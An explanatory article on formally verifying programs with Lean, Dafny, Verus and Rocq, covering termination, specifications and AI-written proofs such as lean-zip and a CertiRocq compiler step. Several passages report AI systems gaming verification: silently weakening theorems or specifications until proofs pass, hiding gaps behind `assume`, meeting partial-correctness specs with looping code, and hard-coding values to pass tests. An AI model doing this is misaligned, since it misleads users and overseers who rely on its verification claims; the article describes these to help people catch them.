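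The Lean Language Reference uses a `partial` function, `nextPrime`, to show what can still be proved. The function tests one number after another until it finds a prime. It always terminates, because there are infinitely many primes, but proving this in Lean would take some effort. Two other functions insert its result into the same sentence in different ways. Lean can prove these two equal, because they would be equal whatever `nextPrime` returned. But we can't use the definition of `nextPrime` to prove that it returns a prime. So if an AI system marks a function as `partial`, a proof about the surrounding code doesn't show that the function computes the right value.

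The keyword `partial_fixpoint`, which Breitner called "brand-new" in 2025, makes the defining equation available as a theorem. Lean has to make sure that the equation has a solution, and the equation for `steps` might not have one. If some number n returned to itself after k steps without reaching 1, the equation would imply that steps n = steps n + k, but no natural number equals itself plus k when k is positive.

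Lean avoids such contradictions by accepting only two forms of recursion. In one, the function returns the result of the recursive call unchanged. An example is a function that searches upwards for the first number with some property. If no number has the property, the equation says only that the result for i equals the result for i + 1, and a function that always returns 42 satisfies this. In the other form, the function returns a type such as `Option`, which has a value to stand for "no result":

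```lean
def stepsOpt (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then some 0 else (· + 1) <$> stepsOpt (next n)
partial_fixpoint
```

In the logic, `stepsOpt n` is `none` if the calls never end. In that case, the compiled program runs forever instead of returning `none`.

For functions like `stepsOpt`, Lean also generates a theorem for proving that every returned result has some property. As in induction, we assume that the results of the recursive calls have the property and show that the result of the whole function has it. We can then prove that if `stepsOpt n` is `some k`, n reaches 1 after k steps (or is already 0 or 1), without knowing whether the Collatz conjecture is true.

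### Servers and delayed results

A web server or an operating system should never terminate. It should instead be productive, which means that each piece of output arrives after finitely many steps. For example, the definition

from n = n, followed by from (n + 1)

describes an infinite sequence of numbers. It is productive, because anyone who asks for the next number gets it at once. A program that searches this sequence for a number smaller than 0 is not productive, because it never finds anything to output.

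Agda and Rocq have types for infinite data. Their checkers accept a recursive definition if it produces some output before each recursive call. This rule mirrors structural recursion, which requires a function to consume some input before each recursive call. Both rules reject some definitions that would work.

Another way to verify a server is to separate the step that handles one request from the loop that repeats it. The step is an ordinary total function that takes the server's current state and a request and returns a new state and a response. The programmer proves that the step terminates and that it preserves any property that must always hold, such as no account balance being negative. A short loop then calls the step forever. The loop may be `partial`, in which case someone has to check it by reading it.

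Infinite data can also represent computations that might not finish. In 2005 Venanzio Capretta proposed a type, often written `Delay A`, with two kinds of value: `now a`, where `a` is a finished result of type `A`, and `later d`, where `d` is another value of type `Delay A`. A computation that needs three more steps is `later (later (later (now a)))`, and one that runs forever is an endless chain of `later` steps.

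Even the endless chain is productive, since each later is a piece of output. A function that may loop therefore becomes a total function that returns a Delay. The chain has type Delay A, not A, so it doesn't prove A. Constable and Smith's type Ā, from the previous section, similarly prevents a looping program from counting as a proof of A. To prove that a particular computation terminates, we show that its chain ends in now a, and the number of laters before it serves as the fuel.

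### Partial and total correctness

A program is partially correct if every result it returns meets the specification. It is totally correct if it also always returns a result. The theorem above about `stepsOpt` states partial correctness. For an ordinary Lean function, Lean checks termination when the function is defined, so a proof that all its results meet the specification establishes total correctness.

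A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for every specification, because it never returns a wrong result. An AI system asked for a sorting function and a proof of partial correctness could supply such a program. A single test would expose it, but might not expose a function that loops forever only on rare inputs.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requires total correctness by default. Each loop and recursive function needs a measure, which the programmer writes in a `decreases` clause if Dafny can't infer it. Writing `decreases *` on a loop or method allows it to run forever, but every method that calls it then needs `decreases *` too. Dafny doesn't allow this for lemmas, because a lemma that never terminates could be used to prove anything.

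Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, also requires measures for recursive functions in specifications and proofs. Its early versions did not require them for the code that runs, so they established only partial correctness. Newer versions require a `decreases` clause for that code too, but the programmer can turn this requirement off for a function. Anyone who reads that an AI-written program "passes Verus" should therefore check whether its author turned the requirement off.

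### Why a total language can't run its own programs

Requiring every function to terminate has a price. In a language where all programs terminate, nobody can write an interpreter for that same language, meaning a program that takes the code of any other program and runs it. The proof considers programs that take a natural number and return one:

1. Number all such programs. Suppose that the language can define a function run, where run(p, n) is the result of program number p on input n.
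2. Then it can also define g(n) = run(n, n) + 1.
3. Since g is itself a program in the language, it has a number, which we can call c.
4. By the definition of g, g(c) = run(c, c) + 1. But run(c, c) is the result of program c on input c, which is g(c). So g(c) = g(c) + 1, which is impossible.

In a language with general recursion there is no contradiction, because g(c) simply runs forever.

The same argument shows that some terminating functions have no termination proof in Lean. One example is a program that takes n, searches through Lean proofs until it finds the nth function with a termination proof, runs that function on n and adds 1. If Lean's logic is sound, this program always terminates, but it differs from every function that Lean can prove to terminate.

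*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg, 2016) qualifies the result. It presents an interpreter written in System Fω for System Fω itself, a typed lambda calculus in which every program terminates. The code of each program has a type that records the program's own type, and the interpreter turns the code of a program of type A into a value of type A. The proof above needs to run a program on its own code, and these types rule out that step. The result still holds when the code is a number or plain text, as it is for most practical interpreters.

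The limit rarely prevents anyone from writing a useful program. An interpreter with fuel is total, and it gives the right answer whenever the fuel is at least the program's running time. So a total language with ordinary arithmetic and data can express any computation whose running time it can bound, and in Lean the bound can be astronomically large.

### Termination and speed

A termination proof doesn't show that a program finishes in a reasonable time. Lean accepts Ackermann's function at once, and ack 3 3 is only 61, but ack 4 2 is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, which has 19,729 digits. The definition builds its results by repeatedly adding 1, so computing ack 4 2 would take at least about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, more than any computer could finish.

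A function can look ordinary and pass Lean's termination check but still be very slow. In the usual recursive definition of the Fibonacci numbers, each call makes two more, so computing the hundredth number takes roughly 10²¹ calls if the definition is run as written. A proof of total correctness would not reveal the problem, because the function does eventually return the right number. If speed matters, the specification has to limit the number of steps.

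## Stating what the program must do

A proof about a program guarantees only what its type states. We can judge how much a type guarantees by counting the programs that have it. If many different programs share a type, a successful type check doesn't show which of them an AI system has written.

### Counting the programs of a type

The type Bool has two values, true and false. A total function from Bool to Bool assigns one of two outputs to each of two inputs, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such functions.

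| Function | Output for true | Output for false |
|---|---|---|
| identity | true | false |
| negation | false | true |
| always true | true | true |
| always false | false | false |

If someone asks for negation and checks only the type Bool → Bool, any of the other three functions would pass.

Types that begin with "for all" can have far fewer programs. A function of type ∀A, A → A → A has to work for every type A, so its code can't add its inputs, compare them or use any other operation that only some types support. It can only return one of them, so there are two such functions, λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y. For the same reason, the identity function is the only total function of type ∀A, A → A.

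The American computer scientist John Reynolds turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1983, and Wadler made it widely known with *Theorems for free!* (1989). Computer scientists call it parametricity. For a function f of type ∀A, A → A, it means that if any relation R holds between two inputs, even inputs of different types, then R also holds between the outputs. A single relation is enough to show that f is the identity function:

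1. Choose any type A and any value a of that type.
2. Let R be the relation that holds between a and itself and between no other values.
3. R holds between the input a and itself, so it must also hold between the output f a and itself.
4. R holds for no value except a, so f a = a.

A similar argument applies to any function f of type ∀A, A → A → A. Let R relate a to true and b to false, and nothing else. Then R relates f a b to f true false, so f a b must be a if f true false is true, and b if it is false. Since a and b can be any values of any type, the value of f true false determines what f returns for every input.

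A function of type ∀A, List A → List A can drop, repeat or rearrange the elements of its input, but it has to choose them by position, because it can't compare them. So no sorting function has this type. If a function of this type turned [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], it would take the second element, then the third, then the first. It would have to do the same to every list of three elements, so it would turn [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 1].

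These results assume that every function is total and that no function can check what type A is. In Haskell, a function that loops forever also has type ∀A, A → A. In Lean, the classical axioms allow a `noncomputable` function of this type that negates its input if A is Bool and returns it unchanged otherwise.

### Specifying a sorting function

We can compare specifications of sorting in the same way, by listing the outputs that each one allows for the input [3, 1, 2].

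| Specification | Outputs allowed for [3, 1, 2] | A simple program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| the output is a list of numbers | every list of numbers | the identity function |
| the output is in ascending order | every ascending list, such as [1, 2, 3], [7] or [] | a function that always returns [] |
| the output is a rearrangement of the input | the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 | the identity function |
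| the output is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the input | only [1, 2, 3] | a real sorting function |

In Lean, we can write the last specification like this:

```lean
def IsSortOf (input output : List Nat) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ output.Perm input
```

The first half of `IsSortOf xs ys` requires `ys` to be in ascending order, and the second requires it to be a rearrangement of `xs`. A sorting function that returns its own proof has the type `(xs : List Nat) → { ys : List Nat // IsSortOf xs ys }`, which uses the data version of "there exists". Only one function has this type, because the smallest number has to come first, the next smallest second, and so on.

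If we sort records instead of numbers, more than one order may be correct. When we sort people by age and two of them are 30, either may come first. Users often expect tied records to stay in their original order, and if that matters, the specification has to require it.

Even for numbers, the specification fixes the output but not the method. A program that tries rearrangements of the input one by one until it finds one in ascending order also meets the specification. For 20 different numbers, it might have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

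Less familiar tasks need more clauses. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, so that [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2] becomes [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5]. The specification has three clauses, and each rules out a different wrong program.

| Clause | Wrong program that would pass without it |
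|---|---|
| the output is a rearrangement of the input | one that puts 0 at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on |
| elements at all other positions stay in place | one that sorts the whole list |
| elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order | one that returns its input unchanged |

### Valid inputs and correct outputs

Many specifications have a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs for them. Either part can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four mistakes with binary search. The program receives a sorted array and a number k, and must return the first position of k, or −1 if k does not occur.

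| Mistake | Faulty specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| precondition too strict | each number must be larger than the one before | it excludes the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| precondition too loose | the array must have the stated length | it admits [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted |
| postcondition too strict | the output must be a position of k | for k = 24 in the first array, it rejects the correct output −1 |
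| postcondition too loose | the output may be any position of k | for k = 20 in the first array, it accepts 3, although the first 20 is at position 1 |

A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose makes the theorem easier to prove. These mistakes are dangerous because an AI system can deliver a valid proof for a program that mishandles repeated numbers or returns the wrong position. A precondition that is too loose or a postcondition that is too strict requires more of the program than the user did. A correct program will then usually fail verification, so somebody has to investigate.

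If no input satisfies the precondition, every postcondition is provable. Under the correspondence, the theorem is a function that takes an input and a proof of the precondition, so nobody can call it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that translates mathematics into Lean and received the incorrect step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the answer should be 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became a provable theorem.

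The example comes from *FaithformBench* (2026), which tested eight systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. All four models trained specifically for this task often turned wrong input into provable statements. General-purpose models did this much less often.

### The round-trip theorem of lean-zip

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library with proofs, in Lean. Its main theorem concerns zlib, a widely used compression format. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* presents the theorem, which has these parts:

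| Part of the theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(data : ByteArray)` | for every sequence of bytes |
| `(level : UInt8)` | and every compression level from 0 to 255 |
| `(hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)` | if the data is smaller than 1 GiB |
| `ZlibEncode.compress data level` | compressing the data at that level |
| `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (…) = .ok data` | and decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original data |

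The plain requirement is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. In *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026), who leads formal-verification teams at Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses lean-zip as an example of turning such a requirement into a theorem. The theorem includes a size limit that the plain requirement doesn't. The limit came from the fuel in the AI's proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. Larger inputs may work too, but nobody has proved that they do. A June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers shows a later version in which the caller chooses the limit and passes it to the decompressor.

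The theorem would also hold if `compress` and `decompressSingle` both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything. No lossless compressor can make every input smaller. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so two inputs would have to share an output, and no decompressor could restore both. A specification could instead limit how much larger the output may be than the input, and tests could measure how much typical files shrink.

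The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the decompressor as exactly the inverse of the compressor. The theorem establishes this in only one direction, that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. It doesn't cover compressed files that come from other programs, or damaged and malicious ones. The compressor and decompressor could even contain the same mistake about the zlib format, in which case they would work with each other but not with other zlib programs.

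For these reasons, anyone who wants to use lean-zip should ask what else its developers proved or tested.

| Property | Evidence |
|---|---|
| round trips also work for the related formats gzip and raw DEFLATE | proofs |
| the library behaves like the original zlib | the original library's test suite |
| a faster version agrees with the readable one | a proof, still in progress when the first post appeared |
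| the parser for ZIP archives handles bad files safely | no theorems at all |

The archive parser did contain a bug, which a later section describes.

The proof about the faster version uses a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. "When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?" recommends this approach when an obviously correct program is easier to write than a list of properties. For decompression, the simple program could follow the published description of the format step by step. A proof that the fast decompressor agrees with it on every input would then cover files compressed by other programs too. Someone would still have to check the simple program, because any mistake in it would become part of the specification.

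### Formal statements that differ from the prose

A formal statement can look right and still have the wrong meaning. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem much like this one:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so x, y and z can all be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires x, y and z to be positive.

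Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) attains a maximum. The correct statement is that some point x has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y. Reversing the order of "some point x" and "every point y" gives "for every point y, some point x has f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true because x can be y, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

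Reading the statement may not be enough to check it, because it relies on definitions. A specification that uses `IsSortOf` is correct only if `IsSortOf` is defined correctly. Buzzard describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of groups. He thinks the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

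Sometimes the formal text doesn't contain the main claim at all, so checking the text doesn't verify that claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

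A translated proof may differ from the original even when the main theorem matches. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

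They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m, using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument.

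Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error. They argue that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, which still needs ordinary peer review. Lean code often departs from the paper's prose, even in sound work. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collected 4,076 such departures from 171 Lean projects, after discarding projects with incomplete code or wrong statements.

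For software, how a proof reaches its conclusion usually doesn't matter. But documentation often describes what individual parts of a program guarantee, and other programmers rely on those descriptions. If the formal version of a guarantee is weaker than its description, as with the lemma above, their code may depend on something nobody has proved.

### Proofs about a model of the code

The theorem about lean-zip is directly about the program's own functions, because the theorem and the program are both written in Lean. Most software is written in other languages. To verify it in Lean, someone has to write or generate a Lean version, called a model, and prove theorems about that. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, warn that a proof about the model is not automatically a proof about the program. If an AI system wrote the model by reading the code, it may have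 left out an error case, and no proof about the model would reveal the omission.

In one test, researchers asked Claude to write a specification of the database Etcd's implementation of Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. A specification of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Specifications written by the best AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

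A program that follows fixed rules can produce the model more reliably. Aeneas, for example, translates Rust programs into Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) uses Aeneas and runs the Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs to look for differences. Tolmach and Klaus note that fixing an error in a translation rule corrects every translation that uses the rule, whereas an AI translator's errors have to be fixed case by case.

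Engineers can also write the model by hand and test the program against it. For Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, the model is in Lean and the version customers use is in Rust. According to Pant, AWS compares the two on about 100 million random inputs every night and releases a new version only if they agree. This is strong evidence that the two match, but they could still differ on an untested input.

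A compiled program can be verified without a model of its source code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. However, a security property is not a full specification, since a sorting function that always returned the empty list could still be secure.

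### How well AI writes specifications

Researchers have several ways to test whether a specification matches its plain-language description. Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and asked AI models to write specifications for Verus, the verifier for Rust. They made the specifications executable and ran them on the four kinds of cases in the binary search table. Contestants had designed some of the test cases to break other people's programs.

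The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models scored between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Models often failed on problems they could solve correctly in code. Agarwal and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the specifications, and it missed 26% of the failures that the tests had caught.

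Yang and colleagues reported much lower scores for specifications in Rocq, from 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview down to 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Their test used 164 short programming problems and required a Rocq proof that the specification accepts each correct output, so a correct specification could fail because the proof wasn't completed. Even when human experts wrote the specifications, the best model could complete all the proofs for only 50 of the 164 problems. Gemini's own specifications passed on 46, so the difficulty of the proofs may explain much of its low score.

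Passing a verifier is weaker evidence than passing such tests. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,081 AI-written Verus files in which the verifier had confirmed that the program met its specification. Only 42.3% of the specifications then passed checks that they were not trivial, gave the right answers on test cases, and were provably equivalent to a reference specification. In one example, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection. The specification required the output to have the right length but did not require it to belong to the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9].

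The figure of 42.3% probably understates the quality of the specifications. More than half of the files that failed a check did so only because the verifier couldn't complete a proof of equivalence, which doesn't show that the specifications differ. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 reference specifications that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36.

These three studies mostly used models that are well behind the best ones of late 2026. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports a different test of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using mathematics problems with exactly one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to a problem, the formal statement must be wrong. The model did well, with Lean accepting two answers for 1.8% of the problems, but a statement can also be wrong in ways that this test doesn't detect.

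### Finding mistakes in a specification

Even a large set of tests can miss mistakes in a specification. Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications that had passed all their checks, such as replacing n > 0 with n ≥ 0. The test cases exposed 81.8% of the changes. They missed all 72 that made a postcondition stricter, because the programs that the test cases came from still met the stricter version.

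Another way to test a specification is to introduce small errors that make the program return wrong outputs, then check whether the specification rejects the faulty program. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that a rejection shows only that the specification excludes at least one of the program's wrong outputs.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) translates the specification back into English. One model describes the formal text without access to the original requirement, which might otherwise bias its description. A second model then compares the description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model described the specification as keeping everything except the last element, and the second model flagged the mismatch.

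The test of this method used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts, some deliberately mismatched. All 182 faulty specifications for Dafny programs had passed Dafny's verifier. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful texts the method accepted and the percentage of faulty texts it rejected.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one model compares both texts directly | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
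| the same, with a list of harmless differences and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| back-translation by a separate model | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The advantage may not last. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal text, the strongest model did about as well without the back-translation.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) has two AI agents formalise the same description independently. If their results differ in meaning, either the description is ambiguous or at least one agent misread it. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct reading, because both agents may make the same mistake.

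A failed proof can also reveal a mistake in the specification. *KVerus* (2026) describes an AI system that repeatedly failed to prove that a locking step in an operating system preserved certain rules. The claim was false because the specification lacked two conditions, one of which was that the step must stay within the part of the data that the system was locking.

An AI system that can edit the specification might respond to such a failure by weakening the claim until a proof succeeds. Pant therefore recommends checking the specification before the AI writes any code, and summarises the division of labour as "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* enforces part of this division by locking the theorem statement while the AI works on its proof. Locking the specification would not be enough in Verus,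 because an `assume` statement lets a program pass with part of its proof missing. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found weak specifications hidden behind such statements in code that Verus had reported as verified.

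## Having an AI write the program and its proof

Once the specification is settled, an AI system still has to find a program and a proof that the program meets it. Both are terms under the correspondence, so the system can look for them in a single search.

### Finding a term of a given type

This Lean function returns the larger of two numbers, along with a proof that the result is right:

```lean
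def larger (a b : Nat) :
    { m : Nat // a ≤ m ∧ b ≤ m ∧ (m = a ∨ m = b) } :=
  if h : a ≤ b then ⟨b, h, Nat.le_refl b, Or.inr rfl⟩
  else ⟨a, Nat.le_refl a, by omega, Or.inl rfl⟩
```

The type requires a number m that is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. Each branch supplies a number and then proofs of these three facts. `Nat.le_refl` proves that a number is at most itself, and the tactic `omega` proves simple arithmetic facts. In the first branch, the test provides `h`, a proof that a ≤ b, which is the first proof needed. If a model mistakenly returned a in that branch, it would have to derive b ≤ a from a ≤ b, which is impossible.

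For longer programs, AI systems usually write an ordinary function and then prove the specification as a separate theorem. Either way, they are looking for terms of given types.

A computer can always decide whether such a term exists if the proposition is built only from implication, but not if it contains "for all". Almost every specification needs "for all" because it has to cover every input. A computer could still go through all possible terms in order of length and have the kernel check each one. This search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

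The search would also be far too slow. With 20 symbols to choose from, there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences of 50 symbols, and proofs about real programs are much longer than that. Language models help because they guess well. A wrong guess wastes only time, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best applications of language models.

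### Proposing, checking and retrying

Most current systems work in a loop:

1. A person, or a model under supervision, states the theorem.
2. The model proposes a term or a list of tactics.
3. The proof assistant accepts the proposal or reports where it failed and what remained to be proved.
4. The model reads the report, revises its proposal and tries again.

Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers. `total` is the obvious program and serves as the specification. `totalFast` keeps a running total, which saves memory on long lists.

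```lean
def total : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => x + total xs

def totalFast : List Nat → Nat → Nat
  | [], acc => acc
  | x :: xs, acc => totalFast xs (acc + x)
```

The goal is to prove that `totalFast xs 0 = total xs` for every list `xs`. A model will probably try induction first, proving the claim for the empty list and then for `x :: xs`, on the assumption that it holds for `xs`. The empty list causes no trouble. In the second case, Lean rejects the attempt, and its report includes these two lines:

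| | |
|---|---|
| Assumption | `totalFast xs 0 = total xs` |
| Goal | `totalFast xs (0 + x) = x + total xs` |

The assumption covers only a running total that starts at 0, but the recursive call starts at x. The model has to prove something more general, for any starting value:

```lean
theorem general (xs : List Nat) :
    ∀ acc, totalFast xs acc = acc + total xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => intro acc; simp [totalFast, total]
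  | cons x xs ih =>
    intro acc
    rw [totalFast, total, ih, Nat.add_assoc]

theorem correct (xs : List Nat) : totalFast xs 0 = total xs := by
  rw [general, Nat.zero_add]
```

The stronger claim is easier to prove because the induction hypothesis is stronger too. Finding such claims is much of the work in verifying programs, and here the error message almost shows which claim is needed.

The model was free to invent the lemma `general`, but it had to leave the statement of `correct` unchanged. However, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The next section discusses this problem.

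### Proof terms or an automatic solver

Lean and Rocq store the finished proof as a term. Dafny and Verus work differently and don't need the correspondence at all. This Dafny method adds 2 to a number n times:

```dafny
method Double(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == 2 * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && s == 2 * i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + 2;
  }
}
```

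The line that starts with `ensures` is the specification. The invariant is a fact that holds before and after every iteration of the loop. From these, Dafny produces logical conditions, including the following:

1. The invariant holds at the start, so 0 ≤ n and 0 = 2 × 0.
2. If the invariant holds and i < n, it still holds after one more iteration, so i + 1 ≤ n and s + 2 = 2 × (i + 1).
3. If the invariant holds and i ≥ n, then s = 2 × n.

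Dafny sends the conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a condition false. If the solver shows that there are none, Dafny accepts the method without anyone constructing a term whose type is the specification.

| | Lean and Rocq | Dafny and Verus |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI writes besides the program | proof terms or tactics | annotations, such as loop invariants |
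| What fills in the small steps | tactics | the solver |
| What users have to trust | mainly the kernel | the verifier and the solver |

A solver can save a lot of proof writing. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that in CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler. Dafny's users often still have to supply assertions, invariants and measures when the solver can't complete a proof. The same post describes dafny-annotator, a tool in which a language model proposes these annotations and a search procedure tries them.

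Leonardo de Moura, who created both the solver Z3 and Lean, argues for proof terms in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He thinks a solver that only passes or fails a program gives an AI system nothing to learn from. He adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes, or when a developer rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers recall that Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but that minor edits to the code broke its proofs about whole programs.

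His point about feedback is overstated. Dafny reports which condition failed and where, and some verifiers also give an input that makes the condition false. In the termination tests described earlier, a model used a verifier's error messages to repair 31 measures it had first got wrong. The complaint about brittleness is harder to answer, although proofs written with tactics also break when code changes.

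### Using types while the model writes

The checker in the loop above runs only on finished proposals. For simpler types, a checker can run while the model is still writing. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. Before each choice, type-constrained decoding uses a checker to remove every candidate that could not lead to a well-typed program.

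Suppose a TypeScript program has a text variable `s`, and the model has written `let n: number = s.` so far. The checker should accept `length` next, because the length of a text is a number. It should also accept `toUpperCase`, which returns text, because the model could go on to write `s.toUpperCase().length`, which is a number. The checker therefore has to search for a way to get from text to a number, not just compare the two types. This is the same kind of search as deriving one proposition from another.

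In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues built such a checker for a large part of TypeScript. On two standard sets of short programming problems, it cut compilation errors by more than half. When models wrote new programs, the number that passed their tests rose by much less.

No checker can always tell whether a half-written Lean proof has a valid completion. If one could, we could give it any statement with an empty proof and learn whether the statement was provable, and no algorithm can do that for every statement. A checker can still reject a step that is already wrong.

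### Benchmark results

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether general-purpose models could write verified programs from thousands of formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks were not the same in all three languages, but the gap suggests that automatic solvers did much of the proving in Dafny and Verus.

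A year later, models were much better at writing proofs step by step. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent for Rocq that gives a language model tools suited to proof work and lets it work iteratively, much as a human proof engineer would. It has no specialised algorithm for searching through proofs. The agent proved 95.8% of the theorems in PnVRocqLib and 90.3% of those in CoqStoq, two benchmarks drawn from Rocq projects. It improved on two earlier systems, Cobblestone by 42.3% and PALM by 24.7%.

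In these two benchmarks, someone has already stated the theorem and usually designed the program with a proof in mind. An AI system that verifies new software also has to work out which lemmas to state, and a benchmark made of existing theorems only partly tests this.

### The building of lean-zip

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, ran the experiment that produced lean-zip, the verified compression library from the previous section. The AI was Claude, with no special training in proofs and little human guidance. According to "When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?", the work had four steps:

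1. Claude wrote a clean, readable version of the zlib format in Lean, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. This version passed the test suite of the original C library.
3. Claude stated and proved the main properties, ending with the theorem that decompression restores the original data.
4. Claude began a faster version, with a proof that it agrees with the readable one.

The order matters because the tests in step 2 catch misunderstandings of the format, which the theorem in step 3 could miss, before anyone works on the proofs. Step 4 then improves the speed without reopening questions settled in step 3.

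De Moura contrasts this with a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but it was checked only by tests, and de Moura says it hard-codes values to pass them. He also concedes that zlib was a comparatively easy target because, unlike a database or a distributed system, it does one thing at a time and has a clear published description.

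### A compiler proof in four days

Paraskevopoulou, a programming languages researcher, gave Claude a harder task in February 2026. She and her collaborators have spent several years developing CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programs. One of its steps rewrites a program into a simpler form in which every intermediate result has a name, so f (g x) becomes "let y = g x in f y". She had tried to prove this step correct years earlier but had given up because the proof would take too long.

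But Paraskevopoulou had a finished proof for a related step. In her first prompt, she asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study that proof and apply the same technique to the new one. The model planned the proof, wrote its outline and helper lemmas, compiled them, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for many hours without supervision. She told it which part to work on next and explained the reasoning in English in a few places where it got stuck, but she wrote no proof code herself. After about 96 hours, she had a complete proof of roughly 7,800 lines, comparable to one that had taken her several months by hand.

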